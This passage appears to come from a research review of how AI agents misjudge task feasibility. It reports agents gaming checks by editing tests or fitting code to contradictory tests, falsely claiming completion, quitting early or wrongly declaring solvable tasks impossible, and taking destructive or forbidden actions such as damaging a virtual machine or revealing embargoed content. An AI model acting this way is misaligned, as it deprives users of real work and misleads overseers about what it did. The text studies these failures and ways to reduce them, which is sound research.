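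Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the scoring, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Here the tests are genuine and the code passes them, so monitoring for tampering does not detect the problem. In an extreme example Fu gives from research at Google DeepMind, an agent tests only that its function returns an empty list when given one, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

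Passing a weak test should barely raise an agent's confidence. Suppose an agent gives its patch a 50% chance of being right and writes a test that all right patches and 80% of wrong ones would pass. A pass should raise its estimate to 56%, so if continuing is worth 0.6, the agent should keep working. If only 10% of wrong patches would pass, a pass should raise the estimate to 91%, which is enough to stop. An agent that treats every passing test as equally convincing will stop in both cases.

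Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and that better training examples or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue can reduce it considerably. Fu gives no rates and considers the underlying cause unclear.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that 65.6% of runs on AutoLab, a benchmark where agents can submit work for grading several times, ended because the agent stopped. Agents tended to stop soon after submitting something. Once the analysis controlled for this, recent improvement in their results made no difference to whether they stopped. The last submission before the stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions. In 86.7% of these stops, the agent claimed completion in its final message. Some of these claims may be true, but the median stop came after the agent had used only 32% of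 its budget.

Agents also grade themselves leniently when they have no tests. Anthropic reports in an engineering post that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person would find it mediocre, which is one reason to have a separate agent check the work.

Training may encourage all of this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only the final report may prefer a false claim of a full review to an honest admission of skipped files. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a version that skipped it.

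### Wrapping up near the context limit

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long run can fill it. Submitting unfinished work is sensible when the window is almost full, but a mistake while there is still plenty of room.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this mistake in a model the company was building into its coding agent, Devin. Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even with ample space remaining. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition calls the behavior "context anxiety".

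Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop the behavior, so Cognition added reminders at both the beginning and the end. It also found an unexpected trick that worked well. It used a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped each run at 200,000 tokens. Even if the model underestimates its remaining space, its estimate will still be large when it has used only a fifth of the window.

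Anthropic saw the same behavior in its own harness. Summarizing the earlier conversation did not solve the problem, so Anthropic used context resets, in which a new agent starts in a fresh context window with notes from the previous agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that with the later model Claude Opus 4.5, "the behavior was gone" and the resets were no longer needed. The engineering post on self-grading says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior. Neither source gives a rate for either model, nor does Cognition.

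*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up early, but on puzzles rather than in agent loops. The study tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Every solution fitted within the models' limits, but models still abandoned some puzzles because they judged them too long. These cases made up 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had noticed the problem.

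Models that expressed this worry overestimated the length of their responses by about 24%, and the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating leads models to give up. But the researchers asked for the estimates after each response, so the models may have adjusted their estimates to fit what they had just written.

They also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worry. On puzzles with five disks, which the training data did not include, the worry appeared in 12% of responses instead of 28%, and the model solved 25 of 30 puzzles instead of 23. Models that give up in this way usually say so, so these failures are closer to false claims of impossibility than to false claims of success.

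A real shortage of context, time or tokens can't explain many of the newer cases. Smyth and colleagues made sure their files fit into every model's context window. On AutoLab, only 3.4% of the agents that stopped mentioned time in their final message, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), where agents had a budget of 5 million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite delivered a partial file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. In 21 of the experiment's 60 runs, agents made the opposite mistake and used up the whole budget without declaring their work finished.

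## Declaring a task unsolvable: detection and false alarms

The models that gave up on Tower of Hanoi puzzles were wrong to do so, since every solution fitted within their limits. Giving up is right in other episodes, such as when a user asks Claude to fix `auth.ts` but the account Claude runs under has no permission to change the file. Claude does best to end that episode by declaring the task infeasible and naming the missing permission, so that the user can grant it and start again.

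### Unsolvable or only too hard

A task is unsolvable if no sequence of actions available to the agent would satisfy the request, given its tools, its permissions and the state of the environment. The `auth.ts` repair, for example, is routine but unsolvable from an account that lacks the necessary permissions. A task is too hard for an agent if a successful sequence exists but the agent is unlikely to find it.

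*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) represents whether a task is solvable as a value f, which is 1 if the requirements and the environment allow a justified completion and 0 if they don't. The value stays the same even if a better model succeeds where a weaker one failed. It is also 0 when the requirements conflict or leave out something essential. Asking the user a question can often fix such a request, so it is unsolvable only as it stands.

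An agent can make two errors about f.

| | Solvable task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declares it impossible | False infeasibility | Correct |
| Agent carries on | Correct | False continue |

An agent can avoid missing unsolvable tasks by declaring every task impossible, or avoid false alarms by never declaring one impossible. A test therefore has to include both solvable and unsolvable tasks and report both error rates.

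The agent can't observe f directly. If it has searched a shop's website for a phone number and found none, the site may not have one, or the agent may have missed the page that lists it.

### The WebArena hint

In an early experiment, a model badly confused solvable and unsolvable tasks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave agents 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Some tasks were impossible because the site lacked the information or the function, or because the user lacked permission. For example, one task asked for the contact number of a shop that doesn't publish one, and the correct response was "N/A".

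The prompt included a hint to stop if the agent believed the task was impossible. With this hint, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the solvable tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed the hint and ran the tasks again. The table shows the results for the agents that reasoned in writing before each action. The percentages are the published success rates, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Model and prompt | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
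|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hint | 8.63% (67) | 77.78% (28) | 11.70% (95) |
| GPT-4, no hint | 13.02% (101) | 44.44% (16) | 14.41% (117) |
| GPT-3.5, hint | 6.44% (50) | 58.33% (21) | 8.75% (71) |
| GPT-3.5, no hint | 6.06% (47) | 8.33% (3) | 6.16% (50) |

The overall success rate is the average of the rates on solvable and impossible tasks, weighted by the share of each. If a share u of the tasks is impossible, then 8.63(1 − u) + 77.78u = 11.70, so u is 4.4%, or 36 tasks out of 812. Without the hint, GPT-4 succeeded on about 34 more solvable tasks and 12 fewer impossible ones. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 18 fewer impossible tasks and did no better on the solvable ones, so its overall success rate fell by almost a third.

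With the hint, GPT-4's verdicts contained very little information about which tasks were impossible. By the same arithmetic, it declared about 426 solvable tasks and 28 impossible ones to be impossible, so only about 6% of its declarations were right. Declaring tasks impossible at random would have been right 4.4% of the time. The share was low partly because impossible tasks were so rare. If half of the tasks had been impossible, the same two error rates would have made 59% of the declarations right.

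Removing the hint recovered only 34 successes, despite about 426 earlier false alarms, because GPT-4 would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Even without the hint, it solved just 13% of the solvable tasks. Most of the false alarms were therefore correct as predictions that GPT-4 would fail, but all of them were wrong about the websites. A user who believed one would stop looking for information that was there, such as a phone number.

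WebArena's scoring gives weak agents a reason to raise false alarms. A correct declaration that a task is impossible scores 1, while a wrong declaration or a failed attempt scores 0. An agent should therefore declare a task impossible once the probability that it is impossible exceeds the agent's expected score from continuing. If that expected score is 0.13, the agent should declare at a probability of 13%, when about seven in eight such declarations would be wrong. An agent with an expected score of 0.8 should wait until it is 80% sure.

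Reaching 80% confidence that a task is impossible takes a lot of evidence when few tasks are. Suppose 4.4% of tasks ask for something that doesn't exist, and each search finds an existing item half the time. After one failed search, the probability that the item doesn't exist is 8%. After three it is 27%, and after five it is 60%. These figures assume that the searches are independent. An agent that keeps looking in the same wrong place learns almost nothing from its later failures.

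People given largely the same instructions completed 77% of the solvable tasks they tried and recognized every impossible one. The GPT-4 result is therefore evidence about a 2023 model and doesn't show that the tasks were ambiguous.

### Removing the tools a task needs

WebArena has only 36 impossible tasks, so it can't measure false continues very precisely. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic method called FeasiGen to build 1,036 unsolvable tasks. FeasiGen starts from existing benchmark tasks that give the agent a fixed list of tools T.

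Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) first attempt each original task. If all three succeed, FeasiGen takes the sets of tools they used, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and finds the tools common to all of them:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

It then removes C from T and gives the agent the same request. For example, if every successful run called the payment tool, the new version of the task has no payment tool. The method assumes that any tool all three models used is necessary for the task, which is usually but not always true.

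Each agent's prompt contains instructions to assess the task before acting and, if a required tool is missing, to reply only with STOP and the name of what is missing. The agent must not fill the gap from its own knowledge or try workarounds with unrelated tools. The nine models still continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the unsolvable tasks, averaged over four source benchmarks. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped, depending on the model.

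Neither reasoning nor more parameters reliably reduced false continuation. With reasoning switched on, two mid-sized Qwen models falsely continued about 15 percentage points less often, but the largest did so slightly more often, tending to suggest outside services the user could try when it should have stopped. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model did worse than the 70-billion-parameter one because it kept offering partial answers.

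Cheng and colleagues report a large improvement from dividing the work between a planner, which works out which capabilities the request needs, and an executor, which then calls the tools. Averaged over benchmarks, the false-continue rate fell from 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone to 17.5% when it carried out plans by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 alone has a rate of 23.5%, so most of that fall could come from giving the decision to a model that is better at it.

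Comparing each model alone with the same model as planner is fairer.

| Model | False continues alone | False continues as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

Planning lowered the rate for all four models, so dividing the work seems to help. The ranges come from pairing the planner with different executors, which made little difference. But the order of the models almost reversed. Qwen3.5-122B was the worst of the four at noticing missing tools when working alone, and the best as a planner. It may have become better at noticing that tools were missing, or just much more likely to output STOP.

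Cheng and colleagues never ran the pairs on solvable tasks, which are the only tasks that can separate those explanations. They calculated each pair's combined score by adding its stopping rate on unsolvable tasks to the executor's success rate when it worked alone on solvable ones. A planner that stopped every task would therefore get the highest possible stopping rate and still be credited with all of the executor's successes.

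Even for single agents, a lower rate of false continuation may come with less success on solvable tasks. On the StableToolBench tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely continued 13.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 40.7%, but on the original solvable versions GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.9% of the time and DeepSeek 75.9%. False alarms could account for some of that 20-point difference, but so could ordinary mistakes. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often a model stopped on a solvable task.

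### When the label is wrong

Some tasks that FeasiGen labels unsolvable can be solved. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed the label for 268, or 94.7%. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the job. For instance, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a search engine. In two, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five.

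These errors let us estimate a minimum number of false alarms for the strictest pair, Qwen3.5-122B planning for GPT-OSS-120B. Its published rates imply that it continued on about 28 of the 1,036 tasks. If 5.3% of the labels are wrong, about 55 of the tasks were solvable. The pair therefore stopped on at least 27 solvable tasks, even if all 28 it continued on were solvable. At the low end of the confidence interval, with 33 solvable tasks, the minimum falls to five. Some of these stops may be defensible, because an agent told to avoid workarounds could reasonably refuse to use a search engine as a dictionary.

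The effect on the single-agent rates is smaller. If GPT-5.5 continued on every mislabeled task, its false-continue rate on the correctly labeled tasks would be 19.2% instead of 23.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also report that agents correctly completed between 223 (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks labeled unsolvable. They inspected 100 of these cases and found that in 91% the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks. However, for every model and benchmark, the number of completions equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. This would mean that no agent that continued ever failed, yet the paper also reports how many tokens such failures used. The completion counts seem to be counts of false continues, so we can't tell from them how many labels were wrong.

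Benchmarks with hand-written labels have the same difficulty. OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and its makers spent more than 400 hours checking it before release. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how they then dealt with about 300 reported problems, some of them in the feasibility labels. They had labelled the task of changing the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible because the built-in settings don't allow it, but agents did it by installing an extension. Other tasks couldn't be done within a single program but were easy with two.

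Sometimes an instruction's wording makes it unclear whether the task is feasible. For example, an agent can download an image, but not from within the image editor GIMP, and some instructions didn't specify whether the user wanted it done in GIMP. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a computer where Bluetooth is already unavailable. The agent could call this a success, since Bluetooth is not on, or declare it infeasible, since there is no working switch.

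If a solvable task is wrongly labeled infeasible, an agent that solves it by installing the extension gets zero and one that gives up gets full credit, so training on the task would reward false claims of infeasibility. XLANG Lab mostly repaired the scoring programs, and where necessary added restrictions such as "using only built-in features" to the instructions. Such a restriction settles whether the task is solvable by stating which means the agent may use. Without one, there may be no definite answer.

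### Kinds of obstacle and when they appear

A missing tool is probably the easiest obstacle to notice, because the agent can compare the request with its list of tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models on eight kinds of problem, using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a solvable version, which the agent should carry out, and a version with one change to the request, the tools or the environment, where it should refuse or ask the user a question. The agent must handle both versions correctly to get the pair right. Always acting and always refusing therefore both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act can't score more than 25% on average.

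The table groups the eight problems by type. Its last column gives the average share of pairs that the models got right.

| Type of problem | Visible before the agent acts | Visible only during the work | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | No suitable tool | A necessary tool fails | 61% |
| Consequences out of proportion | High-stakes action | A risk emerges | 46% |
| Missing or unreliable information | Missing detail; ambiguous action | Sources conflict | 40% |
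| Contradictory request | Conflicting constraints | None tested | 33% |

Many of these tasks are possible. An agent can make a very large bank transfer, for example, and the reason to hold back is the risk. The benchmark therefore measures quit actions and clarifying questions in general, not only declarations that a task is infeasible.

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the solvable versions and 59.1% of the altered ones. The gap varied widely between models and was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 91.7% and 43.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of solvable and 65.4% of altered tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%, though each got about 59% of pairs right. A user who mainly wants work finished would therefore prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, while one who fears a wrong transfer would prefer Claude.

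Not all failures on the altered tasks are false continues. In 17.8% of runs, the agent withheld the harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In 19.7%, it neither withheld the action nor refused. In the remaining 2.6%, it acted and then claimed it hadn't, or raised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled first and found the contradiction afterwards, which left the traveler with no flight. Checking the rebooking conditions before cancelling would have prevented this.

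Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference between problems visible from the start and problems that emerge later, but two other studies did. Chen and colleagues altered command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and retail tasks from tau2-bench in three ways. Some tasks lack a prerequisite, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have ambiguous or conflicting requirements. The third kind, called a trap, looks normal until the agent reads something while working, for example that an order belongs to another customer.

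Traps were the hardest kind of unsolvable task. With the harness settings that worked best for solvable and unsolvable tasks combined, a GPT-5.5 agent correctly gave up on 44% of the command-line traps and 24% of the retail traps. On the other kinds, it did so at least 65% of the time. All three harnesses tried on 11 new retail traps failed on every one.

The other study, *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju et al., 2026), tests agents that operate apps through the screen, mostly on single decisions. The agent sees one screen and an instruction, and must choose the next action or terminate with a failure status. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as to click the delete button to save a file. Others don't match the screen, such as to click the red button when every button is blue. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in about 11% of these cases. It stopped correctly in 2% of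 50 longer tasks in which the conflict emerged only after several steps.

These results can be reconciled if detection depends on how obvious the evidence is. A tool failure comes late, but it produces an error message, and Liu and colleagues count it among the easier problems. Conflicting sources also appear late, and the agent has to compare two ordinary-looking records to notice them. They were the hardest kind of problem in that study, with 28% of pairs right. The traps resemble the conflicting sources more than the error message. The evidence for a separate effect of timing is thin anyway, since Chen and colleagues analyzed only nine command-line traps.

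### Seeing the obstacle and carrying on

Noticing an obstacle doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. Before any tuning, the GPT-5.5 agent in the study by Chen and colleagues identified the true obstacle in 54 of 64 unsolvable command-line tasks (84.4%), but handled only 26 of the 64 (40.6%) correctly. Correct handling also required the agent to avoid inventing a result, call the designated action for giving up, and state the right reason. Some of the gap may therefore come from tasks where the agent stopped but reported it in the wrong form.

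Liu and colleagues found something similar without requiring a special form. Of the failures on problems that emerged during the work, 74% came after a tool had given the agent the decisive evidence. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2026) studies agents that pursue a goal even when it contradicts itself. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, runs on OSWorld's virtual computers, where an agent can end an episode with DONE or FAIL. Thirty of the 90 tasks have contradictory or infeasible goals. Across nine models, agents set out to pursue the goal in 87.4% of these tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 28.9%, according to a judge model. GPT-5 set out to pursue the goal in 96.6% of them and Claude Opus 4 in 70.0%.

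Nearly half of the thirty goals are impossible, so the low completion rate is not a sign of restraint. False continues on such goals can do far more harm than wasting tokens. One task asks for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk that the computer uses as extra memory. Agents that failed in the graphical settings turned to low-level disk commands, and some damaged the virtual machine so badly that it no longer started. Another agent scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago.

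When a task's goals contradict each other, the agent may be able to follow the literal instruction without achieving its purpose. For example, one user asks the agent to protect confidential files by changing their permissions to 777, which lets every user of the computer read and change them. The agent can do this in one command, and a verifier that checked only the permissions would accept the result, but the files would be less protected than before. The agent therefore needs to point out the conflict.

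These rates don't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until agents reliably showed the behavior. The tasks also have no solvable counterparts, so a model could improve its score by refusing everything.

Agents can also invent something they need when it is missing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) froze episodes from WebArena, OSWorld and a workplace benchmark at points where the goal was visibly unreachable, then asked models for the next action. Depending on the model, 35% to 65% of the answers relied on something that wasn't there, such as a button the page didn't have. In other answers, the model kept searching but neither invented anything nor reported the problem.

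Zhang and colleagues give this continued searching an intermediate score. If that score is half the full score, the published averages imply that GPT-4o reported the problem in only about 8% of cases and kept searching in 33%. They chose moments when the agent already had enough evidence to decide, unlike early in an episode, when more searching can be sensible. The exact shares are uncertain because the judge model agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time.

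### Lowering both error rates

The WebArena hint helped agents recognize unsolvable tasks but also caused more false alarms. A similar prompt worked much better in the screen-based tests by Huang and colleagues. It asked the agent to check the task instruction's logic and the evidence on the screen before acting. GPT-5's correct stops rose from 4.4% to 50.6% on self-contradictory instructions and from 1.1% to 48.4% on instructions that didn't match the screen. Its success on solvable tasks stayed at 76.2%.

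GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-4, which may explain some of the difference. The tests also differ, because an agent can detect a missing red button from the screen in front of it, while a WebArena agent has to decide whether a fact is missing from an entire website. An instruction to check for problems is safer when the check is quick and conclusive. Even on the single-screen test, the specialized screen agents UI-Venus and AgentCPM-GUI barely changed.

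Huang and colleagues then tried changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. They compared activations on solvable and conflicting instructions to find a pattern that indicates a conflict. They also found a pattern that distinguishes terminating from clicking. When the conflict signal passes a threshold, their system, ConflictGuard, adds the termination pattern to the activations, which makes the model more likely to stop. ConflictGuard also uses the instruction to check first.

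Across five open models, the rate of correct stops rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on solvable tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. When Huang and colleagues removed the threshold and applied the termination pattern to every input, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on solvable tasks fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

The 2.6-point loss applies to a single decision, so it could add up over a longer task. If every lost success were a false stop, and each step carried the same independent risk, about 23% of ten-step tasks would end early. On the longer tasks, ConflictGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B's correct stops from 2% to 36%, and the published averages imply that success on solvable tasks fell only from 50% to 48%, or one task in 50. The model still failed to notice or report nearly two thirds of the late conflicts.

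Developers who can reach a model only through a company's servers can't alter its activations, but they can change the harness. Chen and colleagues used an automatic search that proposes changes to prompts, control flow and stopping rules and keeps the best version. One version of the search rewarded only correct handling of unsolvable tasks, and the other gave equal credit for completing solvable ones. The table shows scores before and after the search, on the same tasks used to choose the harness.

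| Tasks | What the search rewarded | Unsolvable, handled correctly | Solvable, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Giving up correctly | 45.3% → 93.8% | Not included |
| Command line | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail | Giving up correctly | 42.2% → 60.9% | Not included |
| Retail | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

The one-sided search produced the better results on unsolvable tasks, but they did not carry over to new retail tasks. The harness it chose got eight of 32 new unsolvable tasks right, the same as before the search. On 32 new solvable tasks, completions fell from 19 to nine. The agent didn't declare any of these solvable tasks impossible, so counting only false alarms would have missed the drop. The new harness seems to have made the agent worse at completing the tasks.

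The harness chosen for both goals completed 19 of the new solvable tasks and handled ten of the new unsolvable ones correctly. That avoids the damage, but two extra successes in single runs of 32 tasks could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues did not test unsolvable command-line tasks outside the search set. The search can therefore improve results on both solvable and unsolvable tasks in the search set, but there is no good evidence yet that it does so on new ones.

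Asking the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility in retail and reversed 2.5% of its right ones. In the command-line tasks, where the measure was slightly different, it fixed none of the failures and turned 13% of the successes into failures. It also led the agent to give up on 3.5% of the solvable retail tasks it had judged correctly and 2.3% of the solvable command-line tasks.

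The harness doesn't seem to explain why some models refrain better than others. In AgentAbstain, open and closed models did about equally well on solvable tasks, but the closed ones passed 62.4% of the altered tasks and the open ones 53.1%. The two groups ran in different harnesses, but a gap remained when Liu and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four models. Newer Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 points over earlier versions on the tasks that called for restraint, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at refraining. The companies changed many things between versions, so these comparisons can't identify which part of training was responsible.

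A direct test would train one model on matched solvable and unsolvable tasks, then measure how often it misses unsolvable tasks and how often it wrongly declares solvable ones unsolvable on new tasks. The pairs in AgentAbstain would suit this training, much as CaRT's paired interviews suited training a model to decide when to stop, but Liu and colleagues use the AgentAbstain pairs only for testing.

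## How a quit option affects cheating, safety and scores

An agent that recognizes an impossible task still has to decide what to do next. Suppose the description of the `auth.ts` repair requires the program to reject expired logins, but one test passes only if the program accepts them. Claude can't both follow the description and pass every test. If Claude gets a reward only when every test passes, it gets none for honest work, however long it continues.

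Claude could keep trying until the budget runs out, which also earns zero. It could claim success with the test still failing, which might fool a user but would not pass a verifier that runs the tests. Or it could pass the verifier without doing the task, either by changing the test or by writing code that passes it but violates the description. If this kind of cheating works with probability h, its expected reward is h, and every other option earns zero. If Claude can also quit, and it purely maximizes reward, quitting is better than cheating only if the reward for quitting is greater than h minus any expected penalty for getting caught.

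### An option to flag the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the benchmark *ImpossibleBench* from such conflicts. They used a language model to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the task description. In one version, the altered tests require two different results from the same operation, so no honest program can pass. They discarded any altered task that an agent could pass with the known correct fix or by leaving the code unchanged, which left 349 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software. Since an agent can pass only by violating the description, its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

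Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test. But the harness returned the test results after each failed submission and let the agent try again, up to ten times, so an explanation didn't end the run. The researchers then added a quit action, a fixed phrase that an agent could submit to flag an error in the task for a human. Submitting it ended the run immediately.

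With the quit option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. On the original, solvable tasks, the option reduced performance only slightly.

The quit option also shortens episodes, which gives agents fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the fall in cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across the models tested only from 33% to 38%. Stricter instructions also had a modest effect on these tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% before the quit option was added. But on short programming puzzles, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% without a quit option.

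Claude Opus 4.1 cheated mostly by editing the tests, and making the test files read-only was particularly effective at reducing its cheating. A quit option therefore doesn't replace access controls. But read-only files can't prevent an agent from writing code that fits a bad test, and hiding the tests altogether reduced success on the original tasks.

### Results on newer models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agents could already exit at any time by submitting a report, but they were told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model completed 120 episodes under varying pressure, some with a warning that a human auditor would review its changes.

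| Model | Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes with a clear explanation of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

In 97% of the episodes where agents cheated, two judge models agreed that the agent's reasoning recognized the conflict. Kimi usually violated the specification openly and asked for a correction to the test. This is much less harmful than Gemini's silence, because a user who knows about the change can undo it.

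Ozer and Nti then added a short passage to the instructions that gave the specification priority, told agents to leave the contradictory test failing, and ended with "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome." No model cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this passage. Because the passage both allowed agents to report a conflict and prohibited cheating, the result can't show how much permission alone would have reduced cheating. All 20 tasks contained a contradiction, so the experiment also couldn't detect whether agents with these instructions might blame a correct test for their own bugs.

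Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents separate actions for stopping, refusing and escalating to a human on seven ImpossibleBench tasks. Without added social pressure, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never edited a protected test in 46 episodes. This is compatible with GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% cheating rate in the other study, where it cheated by changing its solution and never edited a test file. Zhang's main measure doesn't count that kind of cheating.

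The wording of the instructions affected which exit the agents used. Fable escalated in all 13 episodes where the prompt described the tests as frozen and out of scope. It escalated in none of the seven episodes with ImpossibleBench's wording, which includes an instruction to stop. Stopping and escalating both leave the tests intact, but an agent that escalates also asks a person to deal with the conflict. The samples are too small to say much about the other two models.

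*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight models on nine solvable programming problems whose faulty checkers may reject a correct solution or contain a wrong answer. To separate the effect of an exit from that of a prohibition, it gave some agents a tool for reporting the fault, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. The table shows the share of episodes with cheating, out of 360 for each combination.

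| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool reduced cheating with or without the policy, but the policy alone reduced it more than the tool alone. Agents used the tool in 26.4% of episodes with the policy and 16.4% without it. When agents had both measures, all 19 remaining cases of cheating came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with the tool alone than with neither measure.

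Agents solved about half of the problems with or without the two measures. One reason may be that the tool didn't end the run, so an agent could report the fault and still submit a solution. A quit action that ends the episode is riskier, because an agent that quits by mistake forfeits the task.

The tool's estimated effect also comes partly from instructions, since prompts with the tool told agents that escalating "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that a neutral description might have had a different effect. The 193 cases counted as cheating include 70 in which the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. Gomez also left out six models that rarely cheated at the start, so 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models.

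### Quitting to avoid harm

An agent may also need to quit because the next action could do damage. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues studied this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) with ToolEmu, a test in which agents use simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, but the agent can't be sure which person the user means. It can guess and perhaps let a stranger in, or it can quit and explain what it needs to know.

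Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models (counting one model's two modes separately) on 144 scenarios with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model scored each episode from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

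The permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17. The instruction to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03, which Bonagiri and colleagues describe as negligible. But many models hardly ever quit, and their helpfulness scores rose slightly. The table shows averages, calculated from the published scores, separately for these models and for the five that quit in more than a quarter of scenarios under the third prompt.

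| Models | Quit rate | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that quit most | 48% | +0.73 | −0.15 |
| Other seven | 8% | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| All twelve | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Models that used the quit option had both larger gains and larger losses than the overall averages. The tradeoff still looks good when a wrong action could empty a bank account. GPT-5 gained 0.33 in safety while quitting only 12% of the time, partly by being more careful in the episodes it finished, or perhaps by quitting the most dangerous ones.

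The helpfulness score also doesn't measure completed tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72% of scenarios, yet its average helpfulness was 1.034, almost the same as before. If every quit had scored zero, the other 28% would have needed an average of 3.7, above the maximum of 3. The scorer must have given partial credit for quitting, at least 0.28 points on average. This may be reasonable if the agent explained what was missing, but the number of completed tasks could have fallen much more than the 0.03 drop in helpfulness suggests.

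Language models simulated both the tools and the scoring, so the agents never acted on real systems and nobody measured actual damage. The scenarios were also deliberately risky and underspecified. The results show that agents can avoid some accidents by quitting, but not how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary, safe request.

### Credit for giving up

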